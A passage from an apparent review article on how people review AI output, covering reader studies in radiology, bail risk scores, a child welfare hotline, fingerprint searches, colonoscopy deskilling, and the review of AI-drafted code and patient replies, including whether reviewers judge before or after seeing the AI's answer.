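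The reporting task may matter more than the AI's marks. In *Evaluation of the performance of radiologists assisted by AI* (2026), six radiologists read liver scans of patients with bowel cancer. AI cut the median reading time from 38 to 30 seconds when they had to report every lesion, but only from 18 to 17 seconds when they had to report just the suspicious ones. In the second task, AI raised sensitivity from 62.5 to 66.8 percent and left specificity about the same.

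Eye tracking tests more directly whether marks narrow the search, and the results also conflict. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (2026) describes a mammography study by Gommers and colleagues in which readers with AI support looked longer at lesions and covered less of the breast, yet their accuracy improved. A narrower search can therefore help when the AI is good, but it makes the reader less likely to notice what the AI missed. In the 2026 paper's own pilot, readers saw chest X-rays with the AI's boxes already on them. They found the lesions sooner, but they took longer overall and covered more of the lungs.

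None of these studies varied the reading order with the same AI, so they can't show whether readers would have searched more of the image if they had first looked at it without the AI's marks.

### An AI that reads separately

Baek, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, simulated independent review of 6,904 photographs of the back of the eye, using labels that three retina specialists had recorded earlier. The AI and one specialist each labelled a photograph, and a second specialist's label settled any disagreement. No human saw the AI's output, so "first-pass reader" here does not mean first-reader CAD. The researchers compared this procedure with one in which two specialists labelled each photograph and a third settled disagreements.

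The AI version needed 1.02 to 1.11 human readings per photograph, about half the 2.00 to 2.10 for the all-human version. Its sensitivity for diabetic retinopathy (eye damage from diabetes) was 96 to 97 percent, compared with 97 percent for the all-human version. Its sensitivity for retinal vein occlusion (a blockage in a vein of the eye) was 99 percent, compared with 98 percent. Neither difference was statistically significant.

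The results varied much more for age-related macular degeneration, a disease of the central retina on which the specialists often disagreed. One specialist flagged 7.8 percent of the photographs and another 17.4 percent. Depending on which two specialists worked with the AI, sensitivity was 84, 92 or 95 percent, compared with 85 percent for the all-human version. The most sensitive team found about 100 more diseased photographs than the all-human version did. Specificity fell from 100 percent in the all-human version to as low as 97.8 percent in the AI versions, which would mean up to about 126 false alarms.

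Unlike most of the CAD studies, this one counted how many of the AI's errors the humans caught. The ranges cover the three possible pairs of specialists.

| | AI misses caught | AI false alarms caught |
|---|---|---|
| Macular degeneration | 2–20 of 67 | 230–338 of 358 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 17–20 of 37 | 65–70 of 72 |
| Retinal vein occlusion | 0–1 of 2 | 490–492 of 492 |

The specialists caught most of the false alarms but far fewer of the misses, even though the AI could not have influenced them. The researchers had set the AI to flag anything doubtful, so a photograph that it passed as healthy often looked healthy to the specialists too. Judging first would not help reviewers catch such misses.

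The comparison favours the all-human version because the same three specialists supplied most of the answer key, so any mistake all three made was also in the key. The researchers also assumed that the person settling a disagreement would not know the AI's label, which may be unrealistic in a clinic. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the AI.

### How reader studies differ from ordinary work

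Disease is far more common in most reader studies than in screening, and this affects which order looks best. Boone and colleagues scored CAD with a measure of net benefit:

net benefit = change in sensitivity + change in specificity × (1/6) × (1 − *p*)/*p*.

Here *p* is the share of people who have polyps. The 6 comes from a survey in which patients and health professionals would accept, on average, six extra false alarms to find one more person with a polyp. With *p* at 25 percent, experienced readers' net benefit was 6.0 points for second-reader CAD and 3.2 for concurrent CAD. If *p* were 5 percent and the readers behaved the same way, the figures would be about 0.6 and −4.0. The figures for 5 percent depend heavily on small changes in specificity that could be chance, but they show how a tool that helps in a reader study could do harm in screening.

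Readers may also behave differently when nearly every scan is normal. A radiologist may come to dismiss the software's marks, or to treat a scan without marks as safe. Gleeson and colleagues cite mammography data in which readers using AI spent less time on normal cases and slightly more on abnormal ones, so a study in which half the patients have disease probably understates the time a screening clinic would save.

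Readers in a study also know that someone will check their answers. This probably makes second-reader CAD in particular look better than it would in routine use, because its benefit depends on a careful unaided search. The software that Iussich and colleagues used locked the radiologist's first findings before it showed any marks, but locking them can't ensure that the first search was thorough.

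Most of these readings had no consequences for a patient, including those of the dogs' X-rays that Fogliato and colleagues used. Two radiologists in the aneurysm study raised legal worries, which would matter more in clinical practice. Nair and colleagues came closer to ordinary conditions by using scans from people in a screening trial. Iussich and colleagues used current patients, but all of them were due to have a colonoscopy whatever the radiologist reported.

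Researchers can control exactly when the AI's output appears, but a clinic might not. In a German breast screening programme, radiologists could see the AI's "normal" tag in the worklist before they opened the images.

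## Records of systems in use

Courts, laboratories and hospitals that use AI keep records of what their reviewers did with its output. These records come from ordinary work, where a wrong decision can harm a patient or a defendant, so they are less artificial than reader studies. But they are hard to interpret, because most contain only the AI's output and the final decision.

### What an override rate can mean

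An organisation can easily measure its override rate, which is how often its reviewers reject the AI's output. A low override rate can mean either that the AI is good or that the reviewers are compliant, as can the high agreement rate that Nolla reported for its acne system. In an invented example, two offices each review 1,000 yes-or-no answers, and reviewers in each office override 50.

| | Office A | Office B |
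|---|---|---|
| AI answers right before review | 950 | 800 |
| Wrong answers corrected | 50 | 10 |
| Right answers overturned | 0 | 40 |
| Final answers right | 1,000 | 770 |

Offices A and B both have an override rate of 5 percent, but Office A's reviewers caught every error, while Office B's did no better than if they had overridden 50 answers at random.

To tell the two offices apart, researchers need evidence of what reviewers would have decided without the AI. A court can provide it by withholding the AI's output in a random half of its cases. Software can provide it by logging the reviewer's decision before showing its own output, and an organisation can do so by introducing AI in stages and keeping records from before and after. Researchers can also use cases where a fault made the software display the wrong output, if they can later work out what it should have displayed, or they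 can slip test cases into people's normal work.

### A risk score in court

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a court commissioner decides at a hearing soon after an arrest whether to release the person before trial on a signature bond, which requires no payment, or on cash bail, which requires a deposit. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, researchers gave the commissioner a risk assessment in a randomly chosen half of these hearings. A fixed formula used the person's age and criminal history to score the risk of a missed court date, a new crime or a violent crime. A second formula turned the scores into a recommendation, which the commissioner was free to ignore.

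In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed 1,891 of the hearings. They knew what the formula recommended in every hearing, including those where the commissioner didn't see the recommendation.

| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail, when the formula recommended it | 43% | 52% |
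| Cash bail, when the formula recommended a signature bond | 15% | 11% |
| Cash bail, all hearings | 25% | 26% |

Commissioners agreed with the formula's recommendation in about 75 percent of the hearings where they saw it, and in about 70 percent of the half where it was hidden. Seeing it raised agreement by only 5.6 points, with a standard error of 2.0. If the court had shown the recommendation in every hearing, its records would have contained only the 75 percent figure, and a reader could have wrongly concluded that the formula was guiding most decisions. The total amount of cash bail hardly changed, because the recommendation made commissioners stricter with some people and more lenient with others, so that total would have understated the formula's influence.

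The effect was larger for people with high scores. The trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), gives results for people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime. Without the assessment, commissioners gave 58 percent of this group a signature bond, compared with 45 percent with it. Most of the 13-point difference came from people who had to pay $500 or less instead.

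These changes did not improve outcomes. People committed new crimes in 28 percent of cases with the assessment and 27 percent without it, and the researchers found no significant difference in missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness. Griffin and colleagues think the formula was probably poor at telling risky people from safe ones. They also estimate that bail changes the behaviour of only about 5 percent of people, so even a perfect formula could have had little effect.

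Commissioners also had good reason to resist the formula. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated that always following it would have led to more mistakes about missed court dates and violent crime, mainly because it recommended cash bail for many people who would have caused no trouble. Nobody can observe how a person given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond, but random assignment let the researchers estimate the difference in error rates between the two halves of the trial without knowing either rate.

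An average can also hide differences between groups of defendants. An early analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found suggestive evidence that the assessment made decisions more lenient for women at every risk level and stricter for men with high scores.

Other courts have seen similarly small effects. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, concludes that decision aids have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions so far. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* reports that in most places the recommendations are only advisory and judges often ignore them. Judges therefore seem more like the students who discounted other people's calorie estimates than the radiologists who followed wrong categories on mammograms. The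 Dane County trial compared decisions made with and without the recommendation, so it doesn't show whether commissioners should decide before seeing it.

### Wrong scores at a child welfare hotline

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, people can call a hotline to report suspected child abuse or neglect. A call worker then decides whether to "screen in" the report, which means sending someone to investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing workers a risk score from 1 to 20, which software calculated from government records. If the software predicted an especially high risk that the child would need to leave home, it also displayed a "mandatory screen-in" label. Workers could still decide against an investigation if a supervisor approved.

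The county later found that a fault had made the software read some records as zero. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off. Nobody could ethically have run this as an experiment, because it would have meant deliberately giving workers wrong scores about children at risk.

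Workers screened in 66 percent of the reports that carried the label and 57 percent of those that carried it only because of the fault. They therefore resisted the mistaken labels only in part, and still investigated most of those reports. The 57 percent is also higher than the 45 percent for all reports, but many of the mislabeled cases may really have been riskier than average, since most of the errors in the scores were small.

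Workers were much better at noticing scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60 percent of those whose true score was higher and about 30 percent of the rest. Their suspicions were mostly well founded, since after investigating, social workers opened a case for more than half of the underscored reports, compared with 15 percent of the others. When scores were too high, workers' decisions showed no such clear pattern except at the top of the scale.

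Besides the score, the workers knew what the caller had said and could open a county database with hundreds of facts about the children and adults involved, including correct versions of the records that the software had misread. A worker who read about a parent's earlier cases could see that a low score made no sense. It is less obvious what she could have read to show that a score was too high.

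De-Arteaga and colleagues also point out that the workers had learned to make these decisions before the score existed, so people hired later might not read the records as carefully. The software gave no reasons for its scores. If it had listed the facts it used, workers might have noticed the zeros, or they might have trusted the list and stopped checking the database.

The order of events may have helped too. The software can't score a family until someone has reported it, so workers had probably heard the allegation before they saw the score. Their work would then resemble human-first review, except that nobody recorded a decision before seeing the score.

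It's harder to say how much of this was resistance and how much was indifference. A worker who never looked at the score would also screen in more of the reports that were scored too low, because those families had more worrying records. Complete indifference is unlikely, because the screen-in rate for reports that deserved the mandatory label rose from 58 percent before the county introduced the score to 71 percent afterwards. But after the introduction, workers screened in these reports at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low. That is hard to explain if the displayed number caused the rise. The arrival of the tool may have made workers pay more attention to the kinds of history it used.

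De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that workers' use of the score widened the gap between Black and white children. They contrast this with a Kentucky study by Alex Albright, in which judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often when the defendant was Black.

### Ranked fingerprint candidates

Software can search a database for fingerprints similar to one found at a crime scene and return a ranked list of candidates. An examiner then compares each candidate with the crime-scene print. Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012) tested whether the ranking influences examiners by sending 3,680 altered lists to 23 examiners as part of their normal casework, without their knowing they were in a study.

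In the experiment that Dror and Wertheim (2011) describe in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, each examiner received 160 marks, each with a list of 10 or 20 candidates. About half of the lists included the true match, which the researchers had placed at the top, near the top, near the bottom or at the bottom.

The match's position alone did not clearly affect whether examiners found it. They missed it 26 percent of the time at the top, 28 percent near the top, 31 percent near the bottom and 26 percent at the bottom, and these differences could easily be due to chance. But they spent longest on the match when it was at the top, and when they made a comparison quickly, they were more likely to miss a match lower down than one at the top.

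One explanation is that examiners look less carefully at low-ranked candidates because they expect little from them, but this is uncertain. The researchers did not control how long examiners looked, so haste may not have caused the errors. In a later experiment with new prints, the researchers varied the match's position and the displayed similarity scores, and position had no overall effect on misses or time.

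Examiners wrongly declared a match in 49 of 55,200 comparisons, mostly for the first or second candidate on the list. Dror and Wertheim suspected that 37 of these were slips, because the examiner had marked two matches on the same list. The other 12 also involved candidates near the top.

The software puts the most similar prints first, so either similarity or rank could explain why false identifications cluster near the top. Dror and Wertheim reject similarity as the explanation because some false identifications occurred when the true match was further down the same list. That doesn't rule it out, since an examiner who judges candidates one by one can mistake a lookalike for the match before reaching the true one. Their experiment in which they shuffled some of the lists provides better evidence. False identifications again clustered near the top, but the analysis combined shuffled and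 unshuffled lists.

Lookalike prints are likely to cause more trouble in police work than they did in this study. Its database held the prints of just over 3,000 people, while police systems can search tens of millions of prints, so they are much more likely to find a stranger's print that closely resembles the mark.

A laboratory could remove the influence of rank by shuffling every list. Dror and Wertheim say this would be easy, but they don't recommend it yet. The ranking is often right, and examiners can use it to concentrate on the most promising candidates.

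Human-first review needs some adjustment for fingerprint searches. An examiner can't decide which candidate matches before she has seen any, but she can first record the features of the crime-scene mark. In 2004, the FBI wrongly linked Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer, to the Madrid train bombings after a database search returned his print. The US Justice Department's inspector general found that examiners had begun to see features of Mayfield's print in the blurred mark. The FBI now requires examiners to document a mark before they look at any candidate.

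This rule protects the evidence rather than a verdict. If an examiner later adds a feature missing from her original notes, a colleague can ask whether she saw it in the mark or took it from the candidate. The rule does not address the order of the list, and the experiments by Dror and Wertheim did not test the rule. In the face-matching experiments, where a verdict shifted people's ratings, participants could have made a similar record by describing the first photograph before seeing the second.

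### Alerts after a radiologist has decided

The German breast screening study PRAIM used both orders of review in the same system. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covers 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read every scan, and each could choose whether to use a viewer with AI. In the AI group, at least one of the two radiologists used that viewer.

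The AI labeled the least suspicious scans, somewhat more than half of the total, as "normal", and radiologists could see this label before opening the images. For the most suspicious 1.5 percent, the radiologist first read the scan without knowing that the AI had found anything. If she called it unsuspicious, an alert showed the suspicious place and prompted her to accept or reject it. The software therefore logged a first decision for exactly the cases in which she and the AI disagreed.

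| AI group, 260,739 women | Number |
|---|---|
| Scans the AI rated highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Alerts shown, after a radiologist had called the scan unsuspicious | 2,233 |
| Alerts accepted | 1,077 |
| Women recalled for tests after an accepted alert | 541 |
| Cancers found after an accepted alert | 204 |

The German radiologists changed their minds after 48 percent of the alerts. The veterinary radiologists, who also judged first, revised only about 5 percent of the answers that conflicted with the AI's flags. The German radiologists had to respond to each alert, whereas a veterinary radiologist could keep an answer by doing nothing. The German radiologists also saw an alert on fewer than 1 in 100 scans, and accepting it only sent the case to a conference with colleagues, a minor step compared with missing a cancer.

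Screening found an estimated 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the group without AI. The researchers say the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. This is true only where the second radiologist had also passed the scan. That was probably usually true, because the 204 cancers amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women, close to the estimated increase of 1.0.

Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts, and nobody yet knows how many of those rejections were correct. Some of the women whose alerts were rejected may have had cancers that will appear before their next screening. The researchers plan to check after two to three years of follow-up. Until then, the acceptance rate shows that radiologists took the alerts seriously, but not how well they told good alerts from bad ones.

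Radiologists using the AI viewer spent a median of 16 seconds on scans labelled "normal" and 30 seconds on scans with neither a label nor an alert. Some of this difference is reasonable, because healthy-looking scans take less time to read. The researchers suggest that the label "may exploit automation bias" in a useful way, by discouraging radiologists from recalling healthy women.

The same influence could also make radiologists miss cancers. In the AI group, they found 20 cancers among 154,891 scans labelled normal. In the group without AI, where the labels existed but nobody saw them, they found 25 among 107,164 such scans. At that rate, they would have found about 36 in the AI group. A simple calculation suggests that a gap this large would arise by chance about 6 percent of the time.

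But the radiologists sent about 5 percent of these scans to a conference in both groups. If the label had made them careless, they would have sent fewer. The comparison is also unreliable because radiologists partly chose their viewer according to the label. Some read the "normal" scans in the AI viewer, then read the rest in other software that had better tools for examining suspicious images. The researchers corrected their main results for this habit, but they did not correct these counts.

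Records for an older kind of software are much less encouraging. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) studied 625,625 mammograms read by US radiologists between 2003 and 2009. Most of these radiologists had used computer-aided detection (CAD), which spread quickly after Medicare, the public insurer for older people, began paying extra for it in 2002. The radiologists detected 85.3 percent of cancers with CAD and 87.3 percent without it, and specificity was about the same.

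Among the 107 radiologists who used CAD only some of the time, sensitivity was 83.3 percent with it and 89.6 percent without it. When using it, they may have overlooked cancers that the software did not mark. Lehman and colleagues urge caution because this is a subgroup result, and radiologists were not assigned at random to use CAD. The study also did not separate CAD's use as a second reader from its use as a concurrent reader, so it cannot show whether order matters.

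CAD gave radiologists far more false alarms for each cancer it helped find than the AI in PRAIM did. Lehman and colleagues calculate that, on the most favourable assumptions, CAD would help find one extra cancer in 1,000 women while producing 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. In PRAIM, about one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis. The later timing of the alerts may have helped the German radiologists, but so did the higher share of alerts that were correct.

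### Whether unaided skill lasts

Human-first review depends on reviewers who can still judge well without the AI, and years of working with AI could weaken that ability. The first direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera while software draws boxes around possible polyps on the live video.

At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced such software and then randomly assigned colonoscopies to be done with or without it. In a 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues looked only at colonoscopies done without AI. Reiss reports in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds* that the study covered September 2021 to March 2022. According to Sánchez, the 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients in the three months before the centres introduced the software and 22.4 percent in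 the three months after. The drop was 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The random assignment took place only after the software arrived, so it doesn't make the two periods comparable. Sánchez points out that the patients may have changed, that the season did, and that three months is a short time. The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for some differences between patients. HMP Global Learning Network quotes their conclusion that continuous exposure to AI "might reduce" detection without it. Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may have become less attentive when the software was off rather than lost skill.

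A Norwegian trial found no lasting drop in how often doctors detected a polyp of at least 5 mm. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
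| Inexperienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the researchers removed the AI. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times what they had been before (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The equivalent figure in Poland was 0.69, and the Norwegian interval makes a drop that large unlikely among these doctors. The inexperienced doctors are harder to assess because their additional practice by the end could have hidden a loss, and because three of them performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

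The studies may both be right, because they measured different situations. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some patients while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that AI may have a temporary effect that fades after doctors stop using it. The Polish situation is more relevant to human-first review, because a reviewer who records her own answer before seeing the AI's also uses AI every day. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

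A third study found that doctors' unaided detection held steady over about three years after they began using AI. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues are more cautious, because doctors usually improve over three years, and that improvement could offset some loss of skill.

In all three studies, the software marked polyps while the doctor was looking. None included doctors who had to search on their own before seeing the marks, so it is unknown whether regularly searching first would preserve the ability to find polyps unaided, which human-first review depends on.

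## Reviewing drafted text and code

Much AI output is now a draft, such as a reply to a patient, a radiology report or a computer program. A radiologist can record "no nodule" in seconds before she sees the software's marks, but a doctor who wants to form a complete view before she sees a drafted letter has to write the letter herself. Human-first review of a draft therefore takes as long as working without AI, plus the time to read the draft.

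In *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025) found that radiologists in a 12-hospital health system spent an average of 189 seconds on an X-ray report without AI and 160 seconds when they started from an AI draft. Writing their own report first would have taken the 189 seconds anyway, eliminating the 29-second saving.

Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that researchers analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care physicians and concluded that editing an AI's reply may take longer than writing one. If so, human-first review would add little time, but the clinic would also have little reason to use the drafts.

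Comparing two versions of a text or program also reveals less than comparing two diagnoses. If one diagnosis is "nodule" and the other is "no nodule", the hospital knows where to look. But two good replies to the same patient can differ in every sentence, and two correct programs may not share a line, so a reviewer who has written her own version still has to work out which differences matter.

A reviewer can accept something false in the draft or fail to notice what it leaves out. These mistakes match commission and omission errors, respectively. Checking each sentence protects only against the first. *For the record*, a review of research on AI-drafted clinical notes, suggests that omissions may be particularly hard to spot because the clinician has to recognise what is absent.

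Omissions may also be more common than false findings. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a systematic review, describes a large study in which readers rated chest X-ray reports written by AI alone. The readers reported missed findings in 18.5 percent of ratings and false findings in 11.3 percent. Radiologists' reports had a similar pattern, at 17.8 and 9.7 percent.

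### Doing part of the work first

A reviewer who doesn't have time to redo the whole task can do part of it before opening the draft. Suppose a parent writes that a child is vomiting, very thirsty and constantly needs the toilet. The doctor reads the message and notes "possible diabetes, needs to be seen today". If the draft then recommends rest and fluids for a stomach bug, she can compare it with her note and see what is missing. The note won't help with a detail she never thought about, such as the spelling of a drug's name.

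Similarly, a checklist that includes "Does the reply say when to seek urgent care?" prompts the reviewer to look for that advice even when the draft reads smoothly without it. A programmer can write tests before reading the code, deciding what it should return for a few inputs. Checklists and tests catch only the problems their writer foresaw. Someone checking a summary can read the source document first, which keeps the summary from influencing her first reading but leaves her no written judgement to compare with the summary.

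In *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) tried a version of the tests-first approach with 15 programmers. In each task, the programmers had to find the one correct program among five. The correct program came from a standard set of programming problems, and an AI had written the four with bugs. In one condition, the programmers saw all five programs immediately. In the other two, they first answered questions about two tests, and the tool then removed any program that conflicted with their answers.

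| | Right answer | Seconds per task | Self-rated mental load (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the programs immediately | 40% | 328 | 45 |
| First judged whether a proposed output was right | 84% | 284 | 28 |
| First supplied the output themselves | 64% | 254 | 30 |

The rise from 40 to 84 percent was statistically significant, but the rise to 64 percent and the differences in time were not. The order can't explain all of the improvement, because the tool also removed at least one bad program, leaving people fewer to read. The AI had also written the tests, so the programmers did only part of the thinking that writing their own would require.

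One task shows how a first judgement can be wrong. The program had to find the smallest number missing from a list, counting from 0, so the right output for the list 1, 2, 4, 6 is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed output agreed with it, but half of those who had to supply the output said 3. The tool then discarded the correct program because its output was not 3. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might also have accepted a proposed output of 3. But in another task, both proposed outputs were wrong, and everyone who saw them rejected them.

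### Replies written from a source document

In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025) tested cognitive forcing on drafted text. They asked 34 employees of a large company to answer eight questions about its staff policies, with the policy document and an AI's draft to work from. Four of the drafts contained plausible statements that the document did not support.

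The researchers gave each person one of three aids in half of the tasks. One group wrote their own reply before seeing the draft, and another read the document before seeing the question and the draft. The third group saw the draft immediately, with the most similar passages in the document highlighted.

Replies scored an average of 5.8 out of 6 for quality when the draft was sound and 4.3 when it was fabricated. None of the aids significantly reduced that gap. But people used text from only about 13 percent of the fabricated drafts (roughly 18 in the whole experiment), compared with 92 percent of the sound ones. Those 18 or so cases were split among three aids, and between tasks with and without an aid, so the experiment could have missed the effect of a useful aid.

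The low figure also means copied fabrications can't explain most of the drop in quality. People with a fabricated draft lost the help a sound one would have given them. Also, the same four questions always came with fabricated drafts, and those questions may have been harder.

When reviewing drafted text, people can mistakenly keep both their own answer and the AI's, which they can't do with a yes-or-no diagnosis. One AI draft wrongly told an employee that the company credit card was fine for personal hotel bookings. Someone copied that sentence and then added the correct instruction to use a personal card, so the final reply contradicted itself. Ashktorab and colleagues saw people add the AI's text to their own correct answers in this way, and consider it a drawback of asking reviewers to answer first.

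Another participant first wrote that they did not have the information, but after seeing a fabricated draft, they replaced that answer with a confident reply based on the draft. Marcoccia and colleagues had left open whether people who record "I don't know" would stick to it. This participant did not, although one case doesn't show how often this happens. The participant also never pressed the copy button. Of the 142 replies that drew on the AI's text, 45 involved no recorded copying, so a company that monitored only copying would have missed almost a third of them.

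Some participants disliked writing first, and one said it was "always easier to edit someone's work than to start from scratch". On tasks that didn't require writing first, the write-first group used the AI's text 61 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for the highlighting group on its tasks without highlighting. Ashktorab and colleagues suspect that people were making up for the extra effort, although the difference could be chance. They suggest requiring a first answer only when the AI's confidence is low.

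### Starting from a machine-written code review

In code review, a programmer reads someone else's code and comments on its problems. When an AI drafts the comments, human-first review adds much less work than it does for letters, because the reviewer has to study the code anyway.

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) collected 72 reviews from 29 developers. The researchers had put 48 faults, from misleading documentation to logic bugs, into 12 small programs. Developers reviewed some programs unaided, some starting from ChatGPT's review, and the rest starting from a "complete" review that listed every inserted fault. The developers believed an AI had produced the complete review, but the researchers had written it and asked ChatGPT to rephrase it.

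| | No AI review | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems reported, average | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Inserted faults reported, typical review | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Minutes taken, median | 37 | 42 | 50 |

ChatGPT's reviews led developers to report more problems, but most of the additional ones were minor. Two other developers rated the problems' severity from 1 to 3. The inserted faults averaged 2.2, compared with 1.8 for other problems that developers found unaided and 1.6 for other problems that ChatGPT raised. ChatGPT also missed some serious faults, such as a function that converted numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of base 16.

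ChatGPT's reviews contained 42 percent of the inserted faults on average, and developers typically found half of the faults unaided. If developers had searched just as well after reading ChatGPT's review, and the faults they found were unrelated to the ones it found, the final reviews would have contained about 71 percent (0.42 + 0.58 × 0.5). They contained only 50 percent, and Tufano and colleagues concluded that the AI's review had biased the developers' search. That is plausible, but the total would also be about 50 percent without any bias if ChatGPT found mainly the faults that people find easily.

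The line counts have a similar weakness. They show that a shared draft makes reviews more alike, as shared suggestions did for annotators, but they are weaker evidence that each reviewer stopped looking elsewhere. Developers kept 89 percent of the problems ChatGPT raised, so those who started from the same review were bound to comment on many of the same lines. Each of them commented on about as many lines as an unaided developer did, and added an average of four to five problems of their own.

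*Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) goes too far in describing this result as showing that an AI review is "counterproductive" as a starting point. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of reporting an inserted fault were practically the same with ChatGPT's review as without it. The published standard error gives a plausible range from about half the odds to double, so the result is compatible with a substantial benefit or a substantial harm.

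Neither kind of AI review saved time, although the differences in time could be due to chance. Even with the complete review, developers had to read each comment and check it against the code. The complete review raised the share of faults reported from half to nearly all, so AI-first review can work very well when the AI leaves out nothing important.

Tufano and colleagues recommend showing developers the AI's review only after they have finished their own, but did not test that order. *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026) describes a real use of this order in peer review, where the machine-learning conference ICLR gave reviewers AI feedback on reviews they had already written. But it examines the reviewers' experiences rather than the mistakes they caught.

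Developers may prefer to see an AI's review before judging the code themselves. Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, asked ten developers at WirelessCar, a Swedish company, to review two code changes. For one, an AI summarised the change and pointed out possible concerns at the start. For the other, it answered only when the developer asked. Developers generally preferred the summary at the start, especially for large or unfamiliar changes, where they are also least able to notice that a summary has left something out. The experiment did not measure how many faults they found.

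Merely showing reviewers an AI draft can also slow them down. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomised trial at Meta in which reviewers saw code that an AI had written in response to their comments. Reviews took longer, apparently because reviewers felt responsible for checking the AI's code too. The slowdown disappeared when the team hid the code unless reviewers clicked to see it.

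Less evidence exists on how people review AI-written code. *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* (2026) notes that judging code directly requires understanding it, which developers tend to avoid when their priority is finishing a task. In October 2026, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) still listed controlled studies of automation bias among reviewers of AI-written code as future work.

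### Wrong and missing advice in replies to patients

Biro and colleagues (2025) planted errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that 20 primary care physicians reviewed and edited 18 drafts in a simulated inbox. Two errors were incorrect content (a misspelled medication name and outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination). The other two were missed emergencies. One draft overlooked signs of a possible blood clot, and the other treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

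At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and only one physician corrected all four. Between 35 and 45 percent sent each faulty message unedited, so for every error, at least four physicians edited the message but left the error in. A clinic that counts edits as evidence of careful review would have counted those messages as successes.

Only five physicians dealt with the child's emergency. The article does not give exact figures for the other errors, so it can't show whether missing warnings were harder to catch than wrong details. The ketoacidosis draft also contained both kinds of error, since it gave a false explanation and left out the urgent one. A physician who checked only whether its advice suited a stomach bug might have found nothing to correct.

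All the physicians worked from drafts, so it is unclear how many would have missed the same emergencies if they had written their own replies. Some probably would have, since a tired doctor can mistake ketoacidosis for a stomach bug even without an AI draft. The misspelled drug name is easier to attribute to the draft. After the exercise, 90 percent of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75 percent believed the drafts were safe.

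In practice, clinicians use few of these drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals in New York used 19.4 percent of them. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in live pilots edited almost every draft they sent. Drafts with errors are therefore less likely to be sent unedited than in the simulation, but the physicians in the simulation often left errors in messages they had edited.

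Human review can remove most errors from some kinds of text. *For the record* cites research in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. These notes are easier to review than a draft reply to a worried parent, because they should match what someone said, while the right reply depends on a medical judgement that the physician may not have made before reading the draft.

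### Radiology reports that start from a draft

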